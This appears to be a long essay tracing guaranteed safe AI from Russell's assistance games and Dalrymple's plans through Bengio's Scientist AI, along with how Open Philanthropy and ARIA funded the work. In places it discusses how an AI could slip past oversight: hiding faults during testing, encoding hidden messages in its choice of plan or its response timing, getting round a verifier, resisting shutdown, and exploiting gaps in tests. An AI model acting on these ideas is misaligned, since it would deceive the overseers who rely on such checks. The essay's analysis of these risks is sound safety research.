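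A correct specification doesn't help if the model is wrong. Suppose a drone must stay at least 5 metres from people. Its program keeps them at least 6 metres away by the sensor's reading, and in the model the sensor is accurate to within 1 metre, so the proof succeeds. If heavy rain increases the error to 3 metres, the drone may come within 3 metres of somebody. The code is correct, and only tests in the rain would have revealed the mistake in the model.

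Omohundro hoped that AI would help with models too, by translating textbooks and engineering manuals into Lean. People could then check that a bridge design follows the accepted rules without trusting the designer. This would be useful, but an accurate translation would reproduce any gaps in the manual, and an AI can't fill them by proving more theorems.

### What would change people's minds

Dickson's objections would look much weaker if somebody built a DNA synthesiser with a machine-checked guarantee that it makes only approved sequences, and well-funded attackers with strong AI failed for several years to make it produce anything else. The attackers would have to be free to heat the machine, open it and feed its sensors false readings, because sending it unusual requests would test only conditions that the proof's model already covers.

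One reader pointed out that companies already pay for secure enclaves, the parts of a chip that protect secret keys, although nobody has proved that they are secure. If proofs become easy to produce but nobody can sell a device with a convincing physical guarantee some years from now, the most likely explanation will be a lack of models that accurately describe the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's case would also be weaker if attackers kept defeating verified devices through physical effects like Rowhammer about as often as they defeated ordinary ones.

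A test of Russell's approach would need a model of people instead of hardware. Researchers could fit the model to choices people make in familiar situations, set a limit on its error rate in advance, and then check whether it predicts when people would switch off a machine that is doing something they have never seen before. If the errors stayed within the limit, the off-switch theorem would apply beyond its own model. If the model failed mainly in unfamiliar situations, a machine that relied on it would be least trustworthy in those situations, which is also when people most need the switch.

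## How the disputes carried over into guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 Russell co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with sixteen others, including Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper gave their separate projects a common design, which does not depend on a machine inferring what people want by watching them. Most of the objections to those projects also applied to the new proposal.

### World model, specification and verifier

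Dalrymple and colleagues wanted a powerful AI's outputs to be checked before they could affect the world. The AI submits an output, such as a plan for running a power station. A verifier then uses a world model to work out what the plan could lead to, and compares the results with a safety specification. The plan is carried out only if it passes this check.

The paper ranks the options for each part by how rigorous they are. For the world model, the lowest-ranked option is to have no explicit model, which leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the AI's training data. A simulator learned by a neural network is somewhat better. A causal model audited by human experts is better still, and a model proven to agree with the laws of physics ranks near the top. For specifications, the options rise from none, to a neural network trained to imitate human judgements, to rules that people can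 read, to a complete account of what people want.

Verifiers range from ordinary testing to proof. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, explained the stronger kinds within a year of its release in a post titled *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Some verifiers estimate a risk and come with a proof that the estimate would be right if the program ran for long enough. Stronger ones prove that the risk is no higher than some figure, such as 1%. A verifier can also prove outright that something is true, for example that two parts of a machine will never run at the same time.

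An estimate that will eventually be right can still mislead people. Suppose a verifier samples 1,000 possible futures for a plan, and one future in 10,000 contains a disaster. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing no disasters, so the estimate of the risk will probably be too low. Running the verifier for longer corrects this, but nobody can tell from the estimate alone how long is enough. People can rely on a proved upper limit on the risk as soon as they have it, though it may be so high that it rules out a good plan.

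In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann said that many of the authors wanted AI to meet the standards of other branches of engineering. By her account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing under a given load. She gave two reasons why tests alone can't bring AI to this standard. A deceptive system may hide its faults during testing, and a powerful one may change the world so much that the tests no longer cover the situations it encounters.

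### Where the authors came from

The seventeen authors came from four directions, although several of them fit more than one description:

- Russell brought his programme at Berkeley. Tegmark had been writing with him about the risks of AI since 2014.
- Dalrymple brought the Open Agency Architecture. Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who worked at the research organisation FAR AI, took on the job of turning the shared ideas into a paper.
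- Omohundro, Sanjit Seshia, Alessandro Abate, Clark Barrett and Jeannette Wing knew formal methods, and Christian Szegedy worked on machines that prove theorems.
- Bengio was the most prominent newcomer to these proposals. Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan build models of human thought, Joseph Halpern studies reasoning under uncertainty, and Ding Zhao works on the safety of autonomous machines. Joar Skalse had studied how wrong assumptions about people mislead a machine that learns their preferences.

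Goldhaber said that Dalrymple, Tegmark, Bengio and others realised how much their ideas were converging when they met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper's acknowledgements credit the summit and Drexler. That December, FAR AI hosted 149 people in New Orleans for the *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, where Bengio gave the keynote. In April 2024, FAR AI brought some of the paper's authors to Berkeley for its *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, and the paper appeared three weeks later.

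FAR AI describes the participants as scientists who had "independently converged" on the approach. Goldhaber's more careful wording, "to some extent independently", fits the evidence better. Russell and Tegmark had published together for years, and Dalrymple had compared his plan with Russell's as soon as he posted it.

Some of the ideas had also been discussed at Berkeley before Dalrymple's post, at CHAI's October 2022 *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* on "Provably Safe and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". Russell spoke on AI safety, Seshia on formal methods, and Vikash Mansinghka on probabilistic programming, a way of writing human-readable models that represent uncertainty explicitly. The participants discussed whether AGI could be built from transparent parts with well-defined meanings, and how to secure the world's digital systems so that unsafe AI could not run on them. Tegmark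 and Omohundro proposed an answer to the second question eleven months later, but there is no evidence that they got the question from the workshop.

### Two differences between Dalrymple and Russell

In December 2022 a reader could reasonably have taken Dalrymple's plan for a version of Russell's. Dalrymple, posting as davidad, said there was "a lot of similarity" but that his plan used credal sets instead of a single distribution, and preferences stated in dialogue instead of ones inferred from behaviour. He added that Russell had looked into Halpern's logics of probability, which have something in common with credal sets. Halpern later became a co-author, though neither he nor Dalrymple seems to have given that connection as the reason.

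The joint paper moved towards Dalrymple's position on the first difference. The May 2024 abstract by Dalrymple and colleagues described the world model as a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. A July revision added that the model must handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, which they can't.

The paper leaves the second difference open. It discusses assistance games, and a designer could in principle learn a specification from behaviour. But the definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't require this, and Ammann prefers to specify which situations an AI must keep out of. The central idea of Russell's book, a machine that defers because it is unsure what people want, has become optional. I think this is the largest change between the two programmes, though the paper doesn't state that the critics of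 assistance games were right.

### What happened to the earlier objections

In the table, a link is documented if one of the authors has stated it, and inferred if the 2024 design only resembles an answer to the older objection.

| Objection | Who raised it first | What the 2024 framework does | Do critics still press it? | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's prior may be wrong | Milli and colleagues, then Carey, in 2017 | Allows a set of distributions where no single one is justified | Yes | Documented as a difference from Russell; inferred as an answer to Milli and Carey |
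| A machine stops deferring once it has nothing to learn | Soares and colleagues in 2015, then Yudkowsky | Relies on an outside check, and can limit how long an AI runs before it needs a new one | Seldom in this form; they ask whether the AI can get round the check | Documented for Dalrymple's timer, which he offered in place of MIRI's button; inferred for the paper |
| Deep learning does not produce the required kind of machine | Shah | Leaves the large network unproved and checks what it submits | Partly; they doubt that so restricted an AI could compete | Inferred |
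| People can't write the right specification | Russell and colleagues in 2015, as a warning about their own approach | Asks for limits on harm before a full account of human wishes | Yes, above all for language and human psychology | Inferred, though Russell co-wrote both papers |
| A proof about a model is not a proof about the world | Critics of Russell, including Dalrymple | Uses cautious models, monitors the results and keeps a backup | Yes, more than any other | Documented by Dalrymple |
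| Safety costs too much | Cannell in 2022, then Kolly and Segerie | Accepts that there is a safety tax, which reuse of models and specifications could spread | Yes | Inferred |

The third row omits a change of plan. In 2022 Dalrymple expected a model checker to examine the whole network that chose the AI's actions. Ammann now agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models, the numbers that training adjusts, are intractable to reason about, and says guaranteed safe AI doesn't involve doing so. Omohundro likewise describes a "gatekeeper" that lets a language model compute anything but accepts a solution only if it comes with a proof. This answers the objection about deep learning fairly well, but it makes the safety guarantee depend entirely on the gatekeeper's model of the world.

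Ammann conceded that no model is a perfect copy of reality, but replied that it doesn't have to be, because a vague model can still be right. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is true whether the real figure is 20 or 49. That is enough to prove that a machine meets a specification with a limit of 60 degrees, but not one with a limit of 40, even if the machine never gets hotter than 20.

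The question is whether people can make models cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, thought that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect account of one's own ignorance, "which is impossible". Ammann offered a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as a hopeful example. Its designers trained it in a simulation, where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. They added three imaginary springs to represent the rubber, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. This shows that a crude model can be useful, but, as Ammann acknowledged, nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error, so the robot is not an example of a guarantee.

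She relied on a backup for such cases. Engineers can pair a sophisticated controller with a simple one that is known to return the system to safety. The checker then only has to verify that the simple controller could still take over a moment from now.

Suppose a car is 60 metres from an obstacle, travels 8 metres in each step and needs 40 metres to stop. Two more steps would leave it 44 metres, so the clever controller may continue. After one step it has 52 metres left, and two more would leave only 36, so the simple controller takes over and brakes. The check looks only two steps ahead, so nobody has to predict the whole journey. This answers the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, provided that there is something like a brake. An AI that has leaked a secret or talked somebody into something has no equivalent.

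Some of the defenders support different schemes. Omohundro, who wanted DNA synthesis machines to check sequences against an approved list, told Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic judgement of which sequences are safe. Ammann does propose one. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each comparison would require modelling only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she admitted that it is too hard for current technology. Her scheme would do far more than Omohundro's if it worked, but it is also much more vulnerable to Dickson's objection that biology is too complicated to model.

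### Which criticisms were new

A plan can satisfy its specification and still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 different plans would do a job equally well, the AI's choice among them can encode ten bits of information, perhaps as instructions to another AI. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the submitted plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only submit it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single solution, so people would have to add rules for breaking ties. It is also usually harder to prove that no better design exists than to prove that one design works. Ammann was willing to accept a limit on how much information the choice conveys instead.

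A commenter pointed out that even single bits add up, so people would also have to limit how often they used the AI. The AI might also signal by taking longer over some answers. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. If the plan was to avoid tasks where people couldn't verify the answer, this commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would remain.

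Ammann had already narrowed the scope of the approach to areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She did not think it promising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. She also excluded any AI clever enough to discover new physical principles by thought alone. She wanted a secure container for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly, so that people could still get useful work out of it.

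One sceptic found this exasperating. His comment is unsigned, but a reply makes clear that he was Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the authors drafted the paper and had been offered co-authorship. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent need to control current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments. Still, this seems to me the best of the new criticisms, because it doesn't depend on how fast theorem provers improve. Even if a grid controller is proved safe, somebody else can still run a general-purpose AI without a gatekeeper.

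Ammann answered that securing the grid, the water supply and most software would leave a hostile AI with much less to attack. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great but did not count it as an AI safety agenda. Others replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so security and safety are hard to separate.

He also called the whole programme "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered. A defender thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test it. The defender also said that no researcher in the field had promised a significant project for 2024. This defence is fair for the joint paper but weaker for Dalrymple's earlier plan, whose published schedule had promised a toy version in 2023.

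The word "guaranteed" also caused trouble. Martinez Suñe had to remind Dickson that the paper does not rely on a failure rate of zero. One researcher working on the approach compared it to a few slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other safety measures would have to cover, and thought "guaranteed safe AI" was a misnomer if people agreed with this description. Hatfield-Dodds similarly considered monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Calling it pointless goes too far, because a guarantee about a model gives people a good reason to check whether the world is behaving as the model predicts.

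Supporters also had a new argument, that rivals who don't trust one another could each check a proof for themselves. Ammann suggested that the operator of a data centre might prove that nobody had used more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model there, without revealing anything else about the model. Test results are harder to share, because the other side has to either trust whoever ran the tests or see commercial secrets. Dickson's question about how anyone knows that the proof describes the machine in front of them applies here too. Ammann's answer was cryptographic authentication on tamper-resistant hardware, but both sides would have to trust that hardware.

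### In the yearly reviews

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an index of research, listed guaranteed safe AI and assistance games as separate programmes. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry. The index linked to Soares's comment on Dalrymple's plan as a critique. A reader objected that the comment was mainly a summary. It was, but Soares had also said that he was not persuaded. The same reader wanted to remove another critique, by Adam Gleave, because it gave no reasons. The reviews are therefore a poor guide to the strength of the case against the framework. The detailed objections came from Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the people who answered Ammann.

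Dalrymple's influence on the reviews is easier to see. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) classifies research programmes by the problems in his August 2023 list. It counts 24 that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address the tendency of a goal-directed AI to resist shutdown or modification. This tendency was MIRI's old objection, and it had become a standard category in which rather few people worked.

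*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most advanced AI, also cites the paper. Safety cases are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Goldhaber had described the framework in similar terms, as a way to make an affirmative case for safety in a specific area. The citation doesn't show that anyone has built a safety case on the paper.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

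Bengio still considered the problem unsolved two months after the paper came out. In July 2024, he wrote that the world was racing towards machines smarter than people "without a reliable method" of making sure their goals were compatible with human ones (Bengio, 2024).

Bengio's proposal avoids giving the machine goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and takes no actions in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other answers questions by reasoning from those theories. Both parts estimate the uncertainty in their results. Bengio and his collaborators wanted it to help human scientists, to act as a guardrail on AI systems that pursue goals, and to help researchers build still more capable AI safely.

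The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and allow the action only if that chance was low enough. Suppose one theory predicts a 0.1% chance of harm and has a 99% probability of being true, while a rival theory predicts a 20% chance and has a 1% probability of being true. The weighted average is about 0.3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action, whereas a checker that used a credal set containing both theories would block it.

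The disagreement between Russell and Dalrymple over the use of a single probability distribution recurred within guaranteed safe AI. A guardrail that averages over theories is closer to Russell's position. It depends on a trained network giving appropriate weight to unlikely and alarming theories.

A question-answering machine might still influence the world through its answers. If people ask whether a bank will fail and the machine answers yes, their panic can make the bank fail, so training that rewards accurate predictions could teach the machine to cause what it predicts. Under the proposal, the designers guard against this by fixing a training objective that doesn't depend on the machine's interactions with the real world. They can also restrict the machine to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

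Scientist AI keeps the separate world model, the explicit uncertainty and the check before action. But it drops the formal model that human experts have audited line by line, and it calculates a probability instead of producing the proof that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. On the 2024 paper's scales, it is therefore less rigorous but has a much wider range of uses. Ammann saw the two approaches as compatible, and suggested that a system like Bengio's could extract theories from the scientific literature for use in a formal world model.

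The proposal also drops Russell's assistant, but it keeps his idea, which Bengio had praised in 2019, that a machine should be cautious because it is uncertain. It resembles Drexler's planners in having no goals, but the link between them is inferred only from that resemblance.

Bengio helped to organise *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, a workshop that IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, ran with Berkeley's Simons Institute. It opened on 14 April 2025, and its topics included Bayesian approaches to the safety of language models. The workshop thus applied the language of guarantees to language models, the kind of system that Ammann considered least suitable for guarantees. According to IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), the participants discussed how to keep even superintelligent language models safe. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to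 develop Scientist AI.

In the 2024 review, Gleave doubted that the ambitious versions of this research were tractable. He thought that earlier work on Bayesian oracles, which answer questions with probabilities, was neat in theory but left out the hard parts of safety. He didn't say which parts, but he may have meant training the network, since a theorem about ideal Bayesian reasoning doesn't show that a particular network has learned to reason that way. Shah had said the same about assistance games.

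Hatfield-Dodds had a different worry, that AI without goals of its own is "unstable + uncompetitive". Somebody can turn a good question-answering machine into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro acknowledged this danger and concluded that people would have to secure machines and infrastructure against agents that others build. Bengio's guardrail is also meant to protect people from such agents, but it can protect them only from agents whose owners agree to install it.

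## Who funded the proposals, and for what reasons

Russell's programme and Dalrymple's both received substantial funding despite the objections to them. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $17.7 million for Russell's centre at Berkeley between 2016 and 2021. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme under Dalrymple with a budget of £59 million.

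Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and ARIA looks for ambitious projects that are unlikely to succeed without its support. Neither funder seems to have paid because it was convinced that the mathematics would work. Money was scarce when Russell's centre began, but the later record doesn't show general neglect of the proposals. It also contains few explicit doubts about whether they were feasible.

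### Grants to Russell and his centre

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant, it also listed the funding Russell already had for his and his students' research. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, published the later grant amounts in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

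| Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | By 2016 | About $340,000 | Research by Russell and his students |
| DARPA, the US military's research agency | By 2016 | About $280,000 | Research by Russell and his students |
| Leverhulme Trust | By 2016 | About $1,500,000 over ten years | Research by Russell and his students |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching the centre |
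| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | Expanding research and student training |

Good Ventures notes that the 2021 amount changed in April 2024, but gives neither the old figure nor the reason.

Spread evenly, the first grant came to $1.1 million a year and the renewal to $2.4 million. Russell had estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. At those rates, Open Philanthropy covered at most three-quarters of his first-year estimate and later about a third of his long-term one. Other donors may have made up some of the difference.

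Assistance games may have received very little of this money. By Lawrence Chan's estimates, fewer than one in eight of the centre's members worked on them in 2022. If spending had followed the same proportions throughout, assistance games would have received less than $2.3 million of the $17.7 million.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make AI safety a normal part of machine learning. Students would learn about the subject more easily and might build careers in it, and researchers who already cared about it could spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists create new fields, and had the impression that successful philanthropists very often paid for academic centres.

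It also wanted to support Russell personally. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation among his colleagues.

Neither consideration depends on assistance games working. Open Philanthropy's list of topics that the centre might study includes learning people's values from text and video, handling vague terms such as "health" and "death", and allowing for human inconsistency, but doesn't mention assistance games by name. The centre could help build the field even if its best-known idea failed, for example by training students who went on to study something else. Joseph Halpern, one of Russell's seven named collaborators, co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper eight years later.

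When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The forecast is less pessimistic than it sounds, because both things had to happen. If each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of both would be 49%. The spending target also depended on other donors, since the grant supplied only a little over half of the $2 million.

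The grant's page doesn't report the outcome. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 at more than twice the annual rate, so it was presumably satisfied with the centre, but the renewal doesn't show whether the centre had met both conditions by 2018. Even if it had, that would be evidence about the centre's budget and standing, not about whether a machine's uncertainty makes it safe.

The best evidence of neglect is that, in the months before the centre opened, Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who would consider giving the centre substantial money in the near future. It also understood that Russell would not announce a centre without such money. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy expected strong competition for that grant and a decision some months into 2017 at the earliest, so it set its own amount without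 waiting.

### How many people worked on each approach

A yearly index of AI safety research, first published in November 2023, gives rough estimates of staff and funding. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* updated it, and Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the 2025 edition. The staff figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

The table compares the two families with three other kinds of safety research. AI control is research on how to get useful work out of an AI that may be trying to get around its safeguards. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Training on feedback, the usual method at AI companies, means adjusting a model until people or other models approve of its answers.

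| Approach | Staff, 2023 | Money, 2023 edition | Staff, 2024 | Funding announced in 2023–4 | Staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture; from 2024, guaranteed safe AI | About 5 | Very roughly £50 million | 10–50 | Over $10 million | 10–100 |
| Assistance games and reward learning | No estimate | $12.2 million, for Russell's whole centre | 10 or more | Over $1,500 | No estimate |
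| AI control | About 10 | $5.3 million | 9 | $6.4 million | 5–50 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | No estimate | 3 | $123,000 | 3 |
| Training on feedback | About 1,000 | A large fraction of the AI industry's money | Over 1,000 | No estimate | Over 500 |

Some of these figures are almost useless without an explanation. In 2023 Dalrymple's approach seems to have had £10 million for each person working on it, presumably because the compiler counted the people already at work but also included a government budget that nobody had begun to spend. The entry names Dalrymple and two others but not Drexler, so it doesn't show how much support Drexler's own version of open agencies had. Tegmark and Omohundro's project had a separate entry that year, with about one full-time person and an unknown funder.

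The figure of "over $1,500" for assistance games is true but very misleading. Russell's centre was partway through a five-year grant worth about $2.4 million a year, but that grant dated from 2021, so it didn't count as funding announced in 2023 or 2024. The centre also had its own entry elsewhere in the index. The 2023 edition probably overstated the centre's funding. It listed $12.2 million as the centre's resources for 2021, which is close to the full value of the five-year grant from that year and so probably covers several years of spending.

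Whether the open agency work grew is also unclear. The estimate rose from about 5 people to 10–50 partly because the 2024 entry was broader, combining Dalrymple's plan with Tegmark and Omohundro's and also naming Bengio and Russell. The 2025 range was wider still, at 10–100 people, so the work may have grown rapidly or not at all. By then the index also had a separate entry for Bengio's Scientist AI, with 1–10 people.

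The compilers warned readers that they expected the first edition to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. In 2025, Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as the year before, but still used only public information and claimed expertise in almost none of the research. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed, paid for that edition, which described work it also funded.

Rough estimates suggest that far more people trained models on feedback than worked on either family of proposals, but companies have commercial reasons to pay for such training. Among the more theoretical approaches, Dalrymple's was unusually well funded. Funding had not yet led to many publications, though. The 2025 edition lists five outputs each for guaranteed safe AI and assistance games, compared with 22 for AI control.

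### ARIA's bet on Dalrymple

Dalrymple published *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of his ARIA programme, in February 2024 and revised it after inviting comments from the public and experts. He later changed its subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design". Critics of the joint paper disliked the word "guaranteed", but there is no evidence that they prompted the change.

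The thesis begins with ARIA's standard criteria. A programme should pursue a capability that would change people's idea of what is possible, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA. Under the last criterion, neglect is a reason to fund a project, and a project that private companies were certain to pay for would not qualify, however feasible.

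ARIA also gives its directors a great deal of freedom. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), a director usually has three years, with a possible extension of two, to define a vision, fund researchers and show progress. The model comes from the American agency DARPA. The director of this programme had proposed the plan, so the programme's existence is fairly weak evidence that independent experts thought the plan would work.

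The original programme had three parts:

- **Scaffolding** would produce languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- **Machine learning** would give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, with strict governance and security, to develop AI that could use the scaffolding.
- **Applications** would try out the resulting "gatekeeper" in areas such as electricity grids, clinical trials and telecommunications.

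Dalrymple hoped that successful applications would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper of this kind, so the programme was meant to change policy as well as technology.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects under the first part. Most of the team leaders work at universities, and many study category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. The leaders include Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and Kosoy. ARIA wanted the teams to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

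This list suggests that the lowest staff estimates for guaranteed safe AI are too low. If each project had just one person working half-time, the theory work alone would employ the equivalent of 11 full-time people.

ARIA will spend about £17 million a year if it spends the whole £59 million between mid-2024 and the programme's planned end in 2027. This is much more than Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre, but ARIA was paying for groundwork. The money would not cover the world model in Dalrymple's 2022 plan, whose cost he had compared to that of the Large Hadron Collider, which cost billions.

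### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

ARIA had planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals for the £18 million. It then stopped the competition shortly before the final applications were due.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities he had wanted a dedicated team to develop.

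Dalrymple hadn't realised he could cancel the competition so late. He told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

On this account, the machine-learning work lost its funding because others were likely to do it anyway. If a dedicated team needs two years to develop an ability that commercial models will have in one, the £18 million buys almost nothing. This reasoning follows from ARIA's own criteria, and it assumes that the work is feasible. But Dalrymple may also have expected to choose nobody because of the quality of the proposals, which he didn't discuss.

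ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the total budget, to the scaffolding. Dalrymple wanted to extend these tools from controlling physical machinery to verifying software and computer chips and auditing groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send messages over dedicated wires but now use the internet, which gives attackers more ways in.

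Dalrymple also planned to give the tools away, partly so that AI companies could train models with them. A program can pass tests by exploiting gaps in them, but a proof has to cover every case, so a model that learns from a proof checker has fewer gaps to exploit. He called this plan a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful. The drawback, for anyone worried about fast progress, is that public money for safety would help companies improve their most capable models.

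### The gatekeeper loses its central place

In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications part, cancelling the planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and turning to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects finish. The team on one of those projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

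ARIA said the applications had been meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The idea was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA considered false by 2026.

This reason damages Dalrymple's original strategy more than the rapid progress of AI models does, because a gatekeeper protects people only if the same abilities are hard to get without it. ARIA's explanation resembles Hatfield-Dodds's objection to relying on closed, well-understood domains, but ARIA attributes the change to events and doesn't mention him.

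In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The thesis no longer relies on anything like the international consortium in Kolly and Segerie's schedule.

Much of the technical design has survived, including the treatment of Knightian uncertainty, the small trusted proof checker and the research on bargaining. A specification could still limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

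The thesis gives a new reason for this work, which is that AI writes software much faster than people can check it. Ammann cites a test in which one model recreated a 16,000-line program for biologists without human help, a job that would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If nobody can review all this code, companies will either suffer more security failures or avoid useful applications because they don't trust them.

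Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application because the need is urgent and earlier work had succeeded on a smaller scale. In a DARPA programme, formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. But the work needed for a proof has usually scaled poorly with system size, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this.

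Kathleen Fisher, who had led that DARPA programme, later became ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple was already citing the programme in November 2025, before she took over, which suggests that her appointment did not prompt the new direction.

ARIA has since announced eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use is secure. Some involve containing AI agents, and others involve protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. This is a harder test than a game would be, because the programs already exist and real attackers want to break them. The projects won't test whether anyone can write a world model good enough to prevent a global catastrophe.

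### A new director

Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director in early 2026. Dalrymple, who had led the programme for almost three years, became its technical advisor. ARIA describes the move as Dalrymple's decision and says that Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him. It also says that the contracts, funding and goals of the tooling projects would stay the same.

ARIA's directors normally serve for three years, so the handover is poor evidence that the agency had lost confidence in him. He had devised the Open Agency Architecture, and he stepped back just as the programme gave up its original route to influence. But Ammann had helped to make those choices and had already argued for narrowing guaranteed safe AI to areas that scientists understand well.

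ARIA's website used to list the programme under "Mathematics for Safe AI" and now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA still hopes to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but the new applications would be worth having even if those risks turned out to be small.

### Doubts that grantmakers put in writing

Ammann's thesis contains some of the clearest doubts from anyone responsible for the funding. The programme's premise is that AI agents can speed up formal verification without people having to trust them blindly. She acknowledges that how much the agents help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and asks whether it is safe to assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can't make a hostile AI look for a valid proof, or stop it from suggesting a specification with a gap it could exploit.

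She is also unsure how quickly the methods will spread beyond cybersecurity and who will maintain the free software once the programme ends. These questions, unlike the cancellation of the machine-learning work, concern whether the approach will succeed. She treats them as reasons to keep revising the programme.

Adam Gleave's doubt about tractability is harder to interpret. His comment reads like an assessment of a team seeking funding. His "main hesitation" was the direction of its research, theoretical work in support of Bengio's proposal. After a reader complained that he gave no reasons, the 2024 index's compilers kept his comment but noted that it lacked concrete criticism.

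The complaint was fair, but a grantmaker can have good reasons without writing them down. The short comment on one application expressed hesitation rather than refusal, and it was not meant as a full critique of the field. The guaranteed safe AI paper received help from FAR AI, where Gleave worked, despite his scepticism.

Assistance games may have suffered from a more general doubt about older safety theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that once language models dominated AI, people called this theory less relevant because it assumed reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by pursuing rewards. The review calls that judgement already out of date, because companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. No funder of Russell's centre gave this doubt as a reason for withholding money.

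### What grant records leave out

Public lists of grants show only the applications that succeeded. Suppose ten teams ask for money to work on assistance games, and a funder rejects eight because it thinks the research is hopeless. The list will show two grants and no sign of the funder's doubts. It would look the same if those eight teams had never applied, either because they thought the research was hopeless or because they had never heard of assistance games.

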